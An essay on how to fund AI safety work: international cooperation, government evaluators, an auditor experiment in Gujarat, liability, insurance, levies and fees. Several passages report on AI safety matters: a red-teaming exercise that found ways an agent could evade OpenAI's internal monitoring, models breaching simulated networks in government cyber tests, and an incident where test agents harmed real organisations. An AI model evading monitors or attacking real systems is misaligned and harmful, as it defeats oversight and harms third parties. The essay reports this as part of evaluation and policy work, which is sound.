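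Countries actually make this choice repeatedly, so the study also models repeated rounds, in each of which advanced AI fails to arrive with probability p. Both countries can then keep developing AI carefully if each threatens to race permanently once the other does. When p is close to 1, this works as long as the returns before advanced AI arrives are higher when both are careful than when both race. As the technology gets closer, p falls and the temptation to race matters more.

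A threat of retaliation works only if countries can tell who is racing. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways to verify what the other side is doing, and shared testing methods could help. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The model assumes that two identical countries agree about the risks, that advanced AI is certain to arrive, and that there are no bystanders. In reality, the cost c would also fall on countries that are not racing and cannot affect the race by slowing down. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries outside the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", but note that the states with the most advanced AI are themselves competitors.

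### Pooling the money

Fox proposes a shared budget, the Global Alignment Fund, to which eleven countries would each contribute 1% of their public research spending. Fox's upper limit for existing spending on alignment combines $176 million from foundations, companies and universities with $100 million for government institutes, and leaves a generous margin for error.

The 1% rule would divide the cost unevenly. According to Fox, total research spending is 4.93% of the economy in South Korea and 0.65% in India. If governments provide a fifth of that spending, South Korea would pay about $180 million a year and India about $50 million, although India's economy is more than twice as large. Countries that already invest heavily in research would pay the most relative to the size of their economies, whether or not they have the most to lose from AI. Governments may find this rule easier to agree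 on than one based on who benefits, but South Korea would have a reason to ask for a different formula.

To attract countries without advanced AI of their own, Fox suggests giving them access to models in exchange for joining. This is a sensible answer to free riding, since the fund could deny access to non-members. But the fund would not own the models, and the events of autumn 2026 showed that Washington can interrupt access even for a close ally.

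Fox leaves open whether the money should go to research projects, tax credits for companies or a central laboratory called a "CERN for AI Safety", after the European physics centre. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five versions of the CERN idea and finds no consistent view of its purpose. Fox also argues that the money would not be wasted even if alignment proved impossible, because governments would need to know that.

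### What the network of institutes has done

So far countries have shared methods more than funding. Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* set out plans to advance research on the risks of advanced AI and to work towards common testing practices, possibly with joint tests.

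In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It explains how outside evaluators should choose existing tests, get the best performance out of a model, and check automatic scoring against human judgement. It does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards against attack, evaluate AI agents or measure how inclined a model is to misbehave. The serious incidents of 2026 involved agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice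 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to turn to them next. It also describes a Canadian paper on which results evaluators should publish and which they should withhold.

The guide can still save money. If, hypothetically, ten institutes would each have spent $1 million working out the same methods, doing the work once saves up to $9 million. The network's advantage is that it reduces this duplication, but it does not pay for work that no member would have funded.

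Some members have agreed to cooperate more closely in smaller groups. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information about AI risks, work on compatible standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). With only two partners, each can easily see whether the other is contributing.

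On 9 November 2026 nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a broader agreement in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to creating a public repository, which could hold testing tools and protocols. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration sets no budget, and the repository would be open to governments that contribute nothing.

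## Why would a government pay for its own evaluators?

The governments that signed the Paris declaration promised to publish test results for advanced models, but they could get those results from developers, charities or hired firms instead of running the tests themselves. Supporters of government evaluators make four claims: that developers know more about their models than anyone else, that testers go easy on whoever pays them, that some tests need secret information, and that a state able to judge models can decide later whether to regulate them.

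### What the developer knows and what nobody knows

A developer has the training records, the version of the model without safeguards, and the logs of what went wrong. A buyer or a minister sees only the finished product. Used-car buyers face the same problem. Suppose half of the AI models on sale to hospitals are reliable and half have hidden flaws. A hospital would pay $10 million for a reliable one and $4 million for a flawed one. Since it cannot tell which is which, it offers the average, $7 million. If a reliable model costs $8 million to make, its developer leaves the market, and hospitals can buy only flawed ones.

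A trustworthy test costing $500,000 would solve the problem, but the developer of the reliable model would pay for the test itself, because it could then charge $10 million for the model. Buyers' ignorance is therefore a reason to have credible testers, but not by itself a reason for taxpayers to fund them. The case for public funding is stronger when the test result doesn't affect sales. Few customers care whether a model could break into a stranger's network, so a developer earns little by proving that it can't.

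The remedy also depends on who lacks the knowledge. If the developer knows something the government doesn't, a duty to report may be enough, and complying takes little work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned. By its estimate, the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

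Winter and Bullock point out that AI systems can have abilities that their developers are unaware of at first. Requiring developers to report what they know won't reveal these abilities, so someone has to test for them. Even when the developer has run the tests, a ministry needs staff who can judge whether they were any good. This is a reason for a government to employ some evaluators, though it might need only a few if outsiders did most of the testing well.

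### Who pays the tester: an experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too much pollution risks losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the plant.

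The researchers worked with the state pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

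Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were often false. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the repeat readings found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

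The new rules cut that to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors were not the reason for the drop.

The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

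Because plants were assigned to the new rules at random, this is strong evidence that testers who depend on the firms they test can mislead a regulator on a large scale. It is not evidence that governments should do the testing, since the auditors under the new rules were still private firms. The researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, but they made these changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this mattered, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for that step.

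Some of the package would transfer to AI more easily than the rest.

| Feature in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | A public body picks the evaluator for each model | Yes, but from fewer firms than the 42 that audited plants in the first year |
| Flat pay from a central fund | The same | Yes, whether taxpayers or developers fill the fund |
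| Surprise repeat readings | A second evaluator tests the same version of the model | Partly |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator | Only if the repeat test is reliable |
| A regulator that can cut off a plant's electricity | A regulator that can stop a release | Only in countries that have one |

Checking an evaluator by repeating its tests is harder for AI than for chimney emissions. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney, but a model's abilities show only if the tester tries hard enough. If a model succeeds at an attack in three attempts out of ten, a tester who makes only four attempts has a 24% chance of seeing no success, and could then truthfully report that the model failed every time. A lenient evaluator can therefore make fewer attempts or use weaker tools without lying, so whoever checks its work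 would have to compare effort as well as results.

The last row of the table matters most for the public. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator acted on high readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them. An honest report on an AI model might change nothing if nobody can act on it.

Six American companies are about to adopt something close to Gujarat's old rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, the White House said on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

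The comparison with Gujarat may be too harsh on AI auditors. Few people outside the state would hear of a false reading at a textile plant, whereas missing a dangerous flaw in a famous model would publicly damage an auditor's reputation. But losing a client would hurt an auditor with six possible clients more than one with hundreds.

### The hardest test AISI has built

AISI's work is an example of what a public evaluator can produce. Much of its published work tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished three attempts out of ten and averaged 22 steps, according to a summary of AISI's post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).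 A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

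On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Range | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
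| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models were told to get the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password on the research network and were given no further help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

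Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, the software lacked the latest patches, and one of Windows' password defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. AISI calls the result a floor on the models' abilities, since bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance might improve it. That is fair with regard to effort, but the router error and the lack of defenders tend to inflate the result.

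The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute result. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time on the same range. If the router error was also present when it was tested, as seems likely, the error can't explain why its successors succeeded.

### What such a finding is worth

Information is valuable to a government if it changes what somebody does. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside AISI's result. The paper advised British organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them, and fix flaws in exposed systems within hours.

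The agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also estimated that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would have this ability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. That date matters because a developer cannot enforce safeguards on a model that runs on someone else's computer. AISI's other work supports the estimate. In 2025 it found that open-weight models trailed the best ones at cyber tasks by six to ten months, and it has since measured a smaller gap. If open-weight models took six to ten months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, they would do so between May and September 2027. AISI warns that its measurements may not predict how quickly open models will match the most recent advances.

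The value may still be small if nobody follows the advice. Haigh conceded that the advice was not new, only more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

The cost is small too, at least for this one test. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs used about $7,000 of computing. Almost all of the money went on the five months of building. If that took ten people on £150,000 a year, both invented figures, it cost about £625,000. Preventing a single attack on a large organisation could easily repay that. In late November an AI-enabled attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's benefits ministry, and some of its services were still offline a week later, according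 to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. But the money buys only one good measurement, because both Astra models now solve the range every time. AISI can no longer use it to tell which of two strong models is stronger, and will have to build another.

AISI's findings have influenced politics as well. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used them when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to under five months. A prime minister can quote a developer's numbers too, but opponents will then question the developer's commercial motives.

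### Would a company or a charity have published it?

Before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. OpenAI disclosed this even though it had reason to keep quiet.

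Private evaluators also publish their results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not carry out a successful attack on a fully hardened target. That sounds more reassuring than AISI's result, but the two need not conflict, since Zero Energy had some defences off. A government that had seen both reports would know more about the model than one that had seen only one.

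METR, a non-profit evaluation group funded mainly by donations, has gone further inside a company than AISI's published cyber tests do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an exercise, with no government involvement, in which one researcher from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR published this, and OpenAI said the same month that it had extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

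Some private organizations would also find and publish bad news, but a public body has an advantage in comparing companies. A developer tests its own models and has little reason to publish a ranking in which it might place low. AISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its ranges. It has so far reported results on the Zero Energy range only for OpenAI's models, but plans to run it on other companies' models. A charity could do the same if every developer gave it access, but any developer can refuse.

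Government evaluators look strongest on access to models, but this is also where their position is least settled. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, according to Diario TI. But AISI depends on cooperation from developers and from Washington, as it learned in September when it could not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A legislature could give a public body the right to test every model, which would be an advantage over METR, but it could also extend that right to approved private evaluators.

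Government and nonprofit evaluators both work more slowly than companies release models. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy but only four days to run the new model on it, then another 18 days to publish. The public learned the result about two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI didn't comment on the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether it affected the launch. METR's report came out on 22 October and described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

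Private evaluators funded by donors or companies can match industry salaries more easily than a civil service can, and CAISI has already struggled to keep staff. A government can partly make up for this by paying outside specialists for particular jobs, as AISI did with SpecterOps.

Evaluators are harder to rank on independence. METR doesn't depend on the companies it studies for income, which removes the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, but it does depend on them for access. An evaluator that publishes harsh reports may get less access next time. AISI faces a weaker version of this pressure, as well as pressure from ministers. Governments don't always publish their findings either. During 2026, CAISI stopped releasing its assessments of models.

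AISI has at least shown that it will report its own mistakes. It disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, and in August 2026 it published a more embarrassing mistake in its *Incident Report*. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took harmful action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Some safety filters were off and, unlike in Zero Energy, the models were connected to the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and disclosed it a week later. The incident also weakens any argument that public evaluators run tests more safely than the companies, whose own tests went wrong in much the same way.

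### Tests that need secrets

Some questions about a model require classified knowledge to answer. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, for example, then to judge how dangerous the explanation is, a tester must know which step real weapon-makers get stuck on. The officials who know this may be forbidden to say. A government evaluator with security clearance can ask them, but a charity has no access to that kind of intelligence. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in December that the agency was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, CBS News reports.

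However, governments could give security clearance to private evaluators, as they already do for the staff of defence contractors. Secrecy also removes much of the reason to fund evaluation publicly, because other countries cannot use results they cannot read, and outsiders cannot check whether the tests were sound.

Official expertise also doesn't always add much. Diario TI reports that the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the goal, and that AISI's review missed the router error. The AI models found a route every time. So although the argument from secrecy is sound for weapons, it supports a small security-cleared team with good intelligence contacts, and doesn't by itself justify a large public institute that tests everything.

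### Keeping the option to act later

Winter and Bullock's argument does not depend on today's models being dangerous. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such systems could do or which rules would suit them, rules written now are likely to be bad. But a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late to build an agency, because hiring rare experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on preparing for it. Their proposals include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, direct government testing of models, and subsidies for independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

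The value of being ready can be written as p × q × (B₁ − B₀) − c. Here p is the chance that strong rules turn out to be necessary, and q is the chance that the government then passes them. B₁ is the harm those rules would prevent if the government had prepared, B₀ is the harm they would prevent if it had not, and c is the cost of preparing. As an invented example, let p be 20%, B₁ $200 billion, B₀ $80 billion and c $1 billion. Readiness is then worth $23 billion if the government is certain to pass the rules when they are needed, and $11 billion if the chance is 50%. It breaks even at a chance of about 4%.

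The argument's weak point is the difference between B₁ and B₀. If evaluators make later rules only slightly better, say by $4 billion, readiness loses money even if the government is certain to act. Winter and Bullock's evidence that evaluators would help is mostly historical. They describe SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train and was vetoed by the governor. Months later the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed attempts, so the comparison understates DeepSeek's costs, but it does show how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. An agency that tested models regularly could have revised the threshold, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill.

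AISI's experience supports the lead-time part of the argument. Building one good test took five months, and no government could have improvised it in the week after a crisis. The experience also suggests that the money buys limited foresight, since AISI's own forecast for Zero Energy proved wrong within the year.

Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would repay its cost a thousand times over if the other 5% improved the most important invention in history. But almost any AI project could claim a 5% chance of helping, so this argument gives governments no way to choose between a testing laboratory and a bad conference. The argument also depends on money being the scarce resource. If only a few hundred people can evaluate frontier models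 well, a government that hires fifty of them takes many from companies and charities where they were doing similar work.

Opponents of regulation may object that an agency testing for danger will probably find some, and may then press for the powers to deal with it. Winter and Bullock instead expect a better-informed government to react less heavily in an emergency. Both effects are plausible. Opponents could still accept the policy if the evaluators' results could lead to lighter rules as well as heavier ones. For that to work, the evaluators would have to publish tests in which models proved harmless as readily as tests in which they broke in.

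## Should taxpayers or AI companies pay, and in what form?

A government that wants evaluators or more safety research does not have to pay for them out of general taxes, and many people think it should not. The economist Arthur Pigou argued a century ago that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. A coal plant that has to pay for the damage its smoke does will burn less coal or buy filters. If taxpayers buy the filters instead, coal power stays too cheap, and people who never used it help pay for them.

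AI companies look like good candidates for the same treatment. CAISI's whole budget of $10 million is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on its operations last year. Yet some AI companies signed a letter urging Congress to raise taxpayer funding for NIST, CAISI's parent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter.

Pigou's rule covers only part of the problem because it deals with harm, and safety research is underfunded partly because it benefits people who never paid for it. The reasoning that supports charging a company for its smoke also supports paying a company for a safety test that its rivals use. A charge also reaches only companies that a government can tax or sue, so an American levy would miss a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. Who should pay therefore depends on which cause of underspending the money is meant to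 address.

### Liability

Making developers pay damages addresses the externality directly. In the worked example, a developer that bore a fifth of the harm spent $69 million on safety when $230 million would have been best for everyone. Under strict liability, which Weil favours, victims would not have to prove carelessness, so the developer would bear more of the harm. Taxpayers would pay for little beyond the courts, and the developer, which knows its own systems best, would choose how to reduce the risk.

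*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists two that move in this direction. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would both create grounds for holding the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Such a law would help a victim in Hugging Face's position, but it would do much less after an accident large enough to bankrupt the developer.

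Weil has elsewhere proposed collecting damages for a catastrophe in advance, since paying for one could bankrupt the developer. When a small accident shows that a system could have caused a far larger one, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. Suppose a type of flaw causes a hundred accidents of $50 million each for every catastrophe of $100 billion, and the developer can pay only $20 billion. Punitive damages of $800 million per small accident would cover the other $80 billion. But a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that has never happened, based on one small accident. In this example, the punitive damages would also be 16 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten times or more are constitutional.

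Even perfect liability gives a company no reason to do research that mainly helps its rivals.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure themselves against accidents they cannot pay for. Insurance can make people less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard, because a driver with full cover has less to fear from a crash. According to Trout, insurers can still reduce harm, but only if two conditions hold. First, something must already be keeping care below the best level, such as the prospect of bankruptcy or a race for customers, or insurers have nothing to correct. Second, the insurer must have the motive and the means to monitor its customers. It can charge careless customers more, leave them to pay part of each claim, send inspectors, insist on particular precautions or refuse cover.

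Trout's review of theory and past cases finds a fairly consistent pattern.

| | Insurers tend to reduce harm | Insurers tend not to |
|---|---|---|
| Type of accident | Rare, very large, and harming strangers | Small and frequent, or harming customers |
| Policies | A few large ones | Many small ones |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) | A general insurer, or a subsidiary that insures only its parent |
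| Market | One dominant insurer | Many insurers competing for share |
| Law | Strict liability | Negligence, where low industry standards keep claims down |

Pollution is an example of the first row. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has done little good and has sometimes made firms more careless, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made them more careful.

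Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds. A 1981 study used the premiums to estimate that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 study compared both estimates with the accident record and found that the insurers' was closer.

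Insurers did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they had not foreseen at all, and with the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with little data, but not dangers that have never occurred to them. AI may well create dangers that insurers have not thought of, although governments did not foresee the 2001 attacks or the long lockdowns either.

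Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance. In the worse one, the law would require many developers, and many businesses that use their models, to carry perhaps $100 million of coverage for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and learn about the risk only as claims came in. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

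The better insurance mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. They would have to insure against named catastrophes, with a limit of $2 billion or more, through an outside insurer with a strong credit rating. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6–10% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million. Probably nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they don't.

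The $2 billion limit would make little difference to the largest developers. In the worked example, a $100 billion accident wipes out a developer with $20 billion to lose, with or without an extra $2 billion of cover. The requirement would make much more difference to a start-up with $200 million. For the largest developers, the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and from research that the mutual pays for.

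Insurance could also address the public-good problem by funding safety research. Trout describes a compulsory mutual insurer as a forced joint venture on this research, in which the companies that benefit share the cost. It might fund tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to control untrustworthy agents and possibly interpretability. But an insurer has no reason to pay for a speculative new way of building AI that has no bearing on its customers' existing products. Such work would still need public grants, and a government could also contribute to the mutual.

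Insurance misses two other kinds of harm. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital cannot buy cover for the crime, and Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police". Harm spread thinly over many people seldom leads to a claim. Trout also admits that a private regulator may slow the growth of the government's own expertise, which is what Winter and Bullock most want to build. The AI insurance company that employs Trout did not fund the paper, but a compulsory market would benefit firms like it.

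### Levies

An insurer that cannot judge how careful each AI company is will base its premiums on what it can see, such as the size of the business. Trout accepts this but argues that such premiums would still discourage companies from deploying models too fast and too widely. The premiums would work much like a tax on the industry, but a tax is simpler to run.

A tax's effect on safety depends on what the government taxes. Suppose the developer in the worked example has to pay for the four-fifths of the expected harm that it would otherwise escape. It would owe $80 million for each tenth of a percentage point in the chance of an accident, or $400 million at the 0.5% chance it would choose without the charge. So it raises its safety spending from $69 million to $230 million, which cuts the chance to 0.1% and the charge to $80 million. If the government instead charges $80 million whatever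 the developer does, the developer still spends only $69 million on safety.

A levy based on each company's accident risk would make companies bear the expected harm they impose on others, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI accident to a tenth of a percentage point. A flat levy avoids that problem but gives companies no incentive to take more care. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects funds like this to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

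A flat levy can still be a fair way to pay for shared research. The five developers who would each save $20 million from a $50 million tool would each rather let the others pay for it. A levy of $10 million each would buy the tool and leave all five $10 million better off, without any money from taxpayers. Britain pays for research on gambling harm this way. Since April 2025, gambling companies have paid a compulsory levy of up to 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year, a fifth of it for research. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which critics had said made researchers dependent on the industry.

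A levy on computing power or revenue falls as heavily on careful developers as on careless ones, and a levy on only the largest companies misses smaller ones whose models may be nearly as capable.

### Fees for review and inspection

Fees on an industry pay the officials who check its work. They suit the information problem, in which a government needs independent evaluators, but they do little to make companies more careful. The United States has relied on such fees for decades in medicine and nuclear power.

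Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return the agency promised to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire about 600 staff. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the earlier approvals and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe.

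The evidence on independence is more mixed. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons barely changed, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the law took effect to 3.5% in the eight years after. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines caused these problems more than the fees did, but the industry won the deadlines in exchange for the fees. The law also expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies it regulates. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring side effects after approval.

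Under a 2019 law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises more than four-fifths of its roughly $950 million budget from fees. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each power reactor, and licence applicants also pay for staff time, at about $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. Hourly billing usefully makes badly prepared applications more expensive, but it gives the commission no financial reason to finish quickly. Start-ups with new reactor designs complained, and in 2024 Congress more than halved their hourly rate.

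Fees have not made the commission obviously lenient or harsh. Its best-known lapse came in 2001, when it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection that later revealed a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Fees may have had nothing to do with it, since a tax-funded regulator can also worry about an owner's costs.

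Nuclear power also shows the risk of funding a regulator through fees in an industry with few payers. After 2012 the number of American reactors fell from 104 to the low nineties, and those that stayed open had to cover a larger share of the commission's fixed costs. Congress responded by capping the yearly fee in the 2019 law.

AI has far fewer payers than the drug industry. Suppose six developers split a $100 million budget for CAISI, paying about $16.7 million each. If two of them merge, the remaining five must pay $20 million each or the centre loses a sixth of its income. Six companies can also agree on a common position more easily than hundreds of drug companies can. The fee itself would be small for them, since $16.7 million is about 0.14% of Anthropic's operating expenses. Their leverage would come from renewal talks like the FDA's and from their control over access to the models.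 A government could weaken that leverage by fixing the fee in law, collecting it through the tax office and guaranteeing the evaluators' budget even if a company doesn't pay.

### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

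If a law imposed the one-third share on everyone, no company would fall behind its competitors by complying. The law would also raise a lot of money. A third of the US government's $3.3 billion of AI research is $1.1 billion, or 110 times CAISI's budget. Suppose half of Anthropic's $12 billion of expenses went to research, which is a guess for illustration. A third of that half would be $2 billion, more than the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that all donors will give in 2026.

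Little has come of the call to spend a set share of AI research budgets on safety. Crowell & Moring's survey describes several bills on frontier models that would require audits, incident reports or an off switch, but none that would set such a share. Without published safety budgets, outsiders could not tell whether a company met the target. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team within a year. Even under a broad definition, the National Science Foundation spent 10–15% of its AI money on "trustworthy AI" between 2018 and 2022, less than half of the target.

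The proposal's main weakness is that a developer could get much of the way to a third by relabeling its work on instruction-following, which customers already pay for. The term "ethical use" could cover even more existing work. The one-third figure also isn't based on any estimate of the harm the research would prevent. A company that sorts photographs would have to devote the same share to safety as one that builds agents capable of hacking.

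### Grants, prizes and other forms of public money

Some public money will be needed for work that no company or insurer wants, however much companies contribute. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors suggested prizes and commitments to buy as well as grants. These forms differ mainly in who chooses the work and who loses money when it fails.

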